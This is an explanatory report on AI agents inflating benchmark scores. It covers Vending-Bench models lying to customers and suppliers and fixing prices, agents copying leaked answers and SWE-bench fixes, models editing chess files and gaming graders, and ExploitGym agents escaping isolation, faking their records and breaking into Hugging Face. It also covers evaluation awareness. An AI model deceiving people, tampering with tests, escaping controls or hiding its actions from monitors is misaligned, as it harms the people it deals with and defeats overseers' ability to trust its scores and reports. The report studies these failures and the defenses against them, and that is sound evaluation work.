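In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, ahead of about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. The company had estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the record is probably higher now.

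Like a game rating, a score in dollars can stop distinguishing the best models even though it has no maximum. The simulated customers will buy only so many drinks at a given price, which in practice limits how much any strategy can earn.

Luck can also have a large effect, because a model that does well early can buy more stock and earn more later. Suppose four runs end with $5,000 and a fifth with $30,000. The average is $10,000, twice what the model usually earns. A rival that earned $8,000 every time would rank lower on average profit, though a shop owner might well prefer the rival.

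Dishonesty is a more serious problem. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund, then withheld it to save money. It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and used the claim to negotiate lower prices. If a model buys 5,000 drinks for $1.20 each and sells them for $2 each, it earns $4,000 before other expenses. If a lie lowers the cost to $1 each, the model earns $5,000, or 25% more, without getting any better at choosing stock, setting prices or planning ahead.

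The multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models in charge of competing machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, and each keeps its own profits. Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to charge the same prices, which would usually be illegal between real companies. Suppose competition holds the price of a drink at $2 and each drink costs $1. If the sellers agree on $2.50 and lose a tenth of their sales, each one's profit rises by 35%, which raises all their scores although none of them has become better at running a business.

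The models were told to do whatever it took to maximize the final balance, so Opus 4.6 was in a sense following its instructions. It may also have recognized that the customers weren't real. If Andon Labs wants to measure how much money a model can make when nothing is forbidden, money made by lying should count. But a company that wants a model to run a real shop needs to know how much the model can earn honestly, and the final balance doesn't separate honest earnings from dishonest ones. Nobody can tell from the incidents alone how much of the $8,000 came from deception.

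The organizers could find out by running the same models again with realistic consequences, such as suppliers who check claims, customers who dispute charges and fines for fixing prices. A model that had relied on deception should fall in the ranking, while one that had managed its stock well should keep most of its lead. They could also publish the number of broken promises and false statements beside each model's balance, so a buyer could choose a model that earned $7,000 honestly over one that earned $8,000 by cheating customers.

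## Agents that look up the answer or tamper with the test

In Vending-Bench, models raised their scores by lying to simulated suppliers and customers, but they stayed inside the simulation. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, often has access to more, such as a web browser, files that the organizers left on the computer, or the program that calculates its score. Each of these makes a test more realistic but also gives the agent another way to score well without doing the work.

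Suppose an agent takes the 200-question chemistry test on a computer with internet access. It could cheat in three ways:

- Find a leaked answer, such as the key on the class website.
- Exploit a flaw in the scoring rule, for instance if the software gives credit for any answer in the right format.
- Alter the test, for instance by changing the answer key or the recorded score.

New questions help only against leaked answers. They don't fix a scoring program that is carelessly written or that the agent can edit.

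### Answers found during the test

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often agents find a benchmark's answers on the web. They gave three of Perplexity's search agents the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and recorded every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if an agent retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets.

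Each agent found such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of those on SimpleQA, and between 2% and 4% of those on GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, noticed that the dataset gave a different one, and submitted the dataset's answer.

Two of the agents did much better on the contaminated questions from Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the contaminated questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. So few questions were contaminated that this changes an agent's score on the whole exam by half a point at most, which matters only when two systems' scores are very close.

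Leaks may raise scores by more than that, since blocking one website leaves copies elsewhere. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the agents could search only pages published before each test's release, though some of the newer pages may have been legitimately useful. Whether agents find leaked answers also depends on their search tools. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, perhaps because their tools couldn't read its dataset previews.

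Agents can find far more of the answers to older tests online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. The agent retrieved a page with both the question and the answer for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a test from 2022, but for only 1% in MedXpertQA, from 2025. It did so for about 3% of the questions in MedQA, but Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 questions sampled from the same test.

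Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks can raise a score by up to 4%, but the evidence is weak. The agent scored 24.8% on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 20.8% on the 77 of them for which its searches returned no suspicious web address, a difference that matches the estimate. On 77 questions, luck typically moves a score by more than 4 points. On MedQA, the agent scored higher on the questions with no suspicious address than on the full set.

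Questions about recent events leave less to look up or remember. LiveBrowseComp asks agents to find facts from the last 90 days. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, models scored 25 to 40 points lower on it than on BrowseComp, an older test of the same kind, although people solved about as many questions on both. The article attributes the gap to memory, since every model got less than 2% of the new questions right without searching. Leaked copies of the older questions could also have contributed.

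Agents can also create leaks themselves. The forum post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* describes a new kind of contamination that arises when agents' searches interact with shared web services.

### Bugs supplied with their fixes

SWE-bench tests agents on bugs that programmers have already fixed, and software projects normally keep a record of every change. In 2025, a user reported that the project copies given to agents could include changes made after the bug report, including the fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that SWE-Bench Pro later had the same problem.

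SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later changes, but developers may still use old copies or run into similar leaks elsewhere. *Maco-RL* (November 2026) reports that a model retrieved fixes from project histories both on SWE-bench Verified and during training. Retrieving fixes during training may do more lasting harm, because a model rewarded for it can learn to do it more often.

Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, used an AI reviewer to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro problems (*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's history. When Jain removed the history and blocked most of the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

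Opus had used a retrieved fix to pass about 55% of all the problems, but its score fell by only 14 points without that help, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those problems by itself. Dan and colleagues found something similar with another leading model, which had passed 351 problems by copying published solutions. When they blocked the source, the model still passed 237 of those problems (68%).

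Even so, retrieved fixes can change a ranking. Jain also compared the two setups on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

| Model | Ordinary setup | Sealed setup | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
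| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 moves from last to third among these six. Opus 4.8's lead over it shrinks from 15 points to 6, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappears.

Part of the drop may come from losing documentation and other legitimate help along with internet access. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it promotes its own private benchmark. But Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop of any model on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

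### The chess study and the trouble with prompts

In the best-known example of a model altering a test, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research (2025) had language models play Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, on a computer where the models could also reach the files that stored the game. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, changed the position or other files instead of losing in a substantial share of games. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and China's DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

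Whether this counts as cheating is debatable. A model that has access to the game's files and must beat an opponent too strong for it may reasonably conclude that the task is a computer puzzle. The hint may have suggested this to the two models that needed it. Prompts also affect coding agents. Jain saw more attempts to retrieve fixes when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

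Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, call the chess game a toy setting and test models in eight others. In one, the model has to summarize a set of articles, but one of the files is empty. The scoring program checks only that every answer is present and in the right format, so a model can get full credit by inventing a summary of the missing article. In another, one of the checks on a programming problem expects a wrong result, so only incorrect code can pass every check.

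Every model tested exploited the scoring in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and two Claude models least. In four pairs of open models compared before and after reasoning training, the trained versions exploited the scoring between 32% and 170% more often. Telling a model not to use a particular loophole, or letting it give up, reduced the behavior substantially but did not end it, so the prompt explains some but not all of these results.

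A few of the eight settings are open to the same objection as the chess study. In one, the prompt tells the model that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, so a model that chooses that answer may think it is doing what the user wants. The models are also out of date, since most came out in 2025.

### Rates in current models

A more recent measurement comes from Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used AI judges to review 3,810 passing attempts on five agent benchmarks. They recorded a violation only when there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut, and that the shortcut affected its grade or was meant to. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the rates were:

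| Model | Problems passed | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Neither the rise nor the fall is likely to be due to chance. But Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the newest models are more honest. They used existing records from tests with different setups, so Fable 5.1 and Astra may have had less access to the web or to project histories. A problem also counts as a violation if the model cheated in any of its passing attempts, which makes a model with more attempts look worse.

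The rate depends heavily on how much opportunity a test gives agents to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 68% on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents could find many of the fixes, but 13% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of attempts on one METR benchmark and 0.7% on another. The difference may be because o3 could see how the first benchmark calculated its score.

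Some other evidence suggests that the newest models look up fixes less often. When Dan and colleagues allowed internet access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-sharing websites in 5% of its attempts on the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Opus 4.8 had found the fix online in 57% of its attempts in Jain's test. The two groups used different instructions and versions of the test, so the comparison is rough.

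### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified security flaw and bring back a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

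Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. Within hours, agents found a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way.

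They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer. Some built easier copies of the target programs, and others learned to fake parts of their own records. Agents used login details they found exposed online to get into Hugging Face, and searched it for records of other ExploitGym runs. METR concludes that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks without this effort.

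This incident shows that agents can escape from an isolated test and break into another company's computers to improve a score, even when they recognize that doing so is outside their task. A single incident can't establish how often agents would do this. The 700 attackers can't be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because they read each other's messages and hundreds joined within hours of the first successes. METR also worked mainly from the records of agents that had used the message board, and those records provide little information about the tens of thousands of others.

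The conditions were also unusual. About 95% of the agents were copies of an especially persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack.

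Still, the agents cooperated more than once. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6, and new agents were communicating again by July 8. The company has also said that agents had used such boards in training since May. METR wants independent investigators to answer several questions after such incidents, including whether training rewarded the behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That question was outside the scope of METR's six days at OpenAI.

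The incident also doesn't show that anyone's ExploitGym score was inflated. Many of the agents stopped suddenly on July 12, probably before they had submitted anything, and METR did not look closely at what the others submitted.

### Models that recognize a test

The ExploitGym agents recognized that they were being tested and planned around the test's scorer. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures it in two ways. Prompted awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use when asked. Unprompted awareness is when a model mentions, without being asked, that it might be in a test, either in its reasoning or in its answer. Neither measure detects a model that recognizes a test during a task but doesn't mention it.

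Research reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that leading models, when asked, can distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes their behavior. In one study, increasing or decreasing models' awareness of being tested changed their behavior, but in different directions for different models. In another, adding remarks about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removing them, had little effect on the models' answers.

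A model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested will look safer than it is. On a test of skill, the same suspicion can lead a model to cheat. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 and failed because the test computer had a newer version of the software. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug, and was then more inclined to search for that fix than to work one out itself.

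Changing the questions removes one clue that a model is being tested, but a new question in a familiar format still looks like a test, and so does a task with a time limit and a scoring program. Live settings should give fewer clues, because Arena's visitors ask for things they may really want, and anyone might ask a model about next month's inflation rate.

The Institute used records of its staff's work with a coding agent to check how realistic its test scenarios were. It warns that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because many dangerous situations don't yet arise in models' everyday work and could make a model suspicious even when they are presented realistically. Researchers could find out how much a live setting helps by giving a model the same tasks twice, once in a benchmark's usual format and once as ordinary requests, and comparing both its behavior and its guesses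 about whether it was in a test.

### What the defenses catch

Isolation works well to stop agents from looking up answers. Dan and colleagues cut off every connection except the one to the model, and Opus 5 could not reach a code-sharing website in any of its attempts. In one attempt, Gemini disguised a forbidden request as permitted traffic, and the system blocked that too.

But an organizer can block one way of cheating and leave another open. Luo and colleagues describe a problem in which the maintainers had removed the fix from the project's history, but a readable copy of the hidden checks remained elsewhere on the computer. The repair seemed to work because repeating the original cheat failed. However, agents found the copy in one of seven new attempts. After it was removed, no agent reached the protected material in the next set of attempts, and one solved the problem honestly. Organizers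 therefore need to run new agents on a repaired test as well as check that the old cheat no longer works.

Agents are harder to isolate in a benchmark meant to measure web search, because they need the internet to do the task. Isolation can also fail through any service the agents share. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation through a store they needed for installing ordinary software.

Scoring outside the agent's reach protects against tampering. SWE-Bench Pro's original setup ran the checks on the computer the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a simple script could interfere with the software that ran the checks and get full marks without repairing anything. They now copy only the agent's changes to a clean computer and run the checks there. This exposed several agents that had built fake versions of software components they couldn't download. Their repairs passed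 on their own computers but failed on the clean one.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) goes further by using a scoring program that rebuilds the agent's software from source code and runs it under an account that can't read the expected answers or change the score. Its designers also attacked their scoring programs during development to look for weaknesses. Running the software on a clean computer still doesn't expose fake components that the agent includes in its submission, so Dan and colleagues search for those separately. It also doesn't expose fixes copied from the web, because they work just as well there.

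Jain and Luo's group found most of their copied fixes by reviewing transcripts, the records of what an agent did, but the accuracy of this method is less certain. Two of Luo's coauthors independently reviewed 39 passing attempts and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34. Most of the attempts fell into the same category, so the reviewers would often have agreed by chance, and their actual agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. The AI judges matched the reviewers on all 31 attempts where both reviewers had chosen the same detailed label, but those were probably the easier cases.

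Agents may also falsify the transcripts. METR found faked actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident. All were small, obvious experiments, but more skillful fakes would have been harder to spot. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on AI reviewers, which made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The reviewers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

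Even combined, these defenses cannot stop a model from reproducing a fix that was in its training data. On the repaired and locked version of SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 problems and the weakest of the eleven systems tested solved 87.2%, but some of those fixes may have been memorized. Ruling that out would require testing the systems on newer problems under the same locks.
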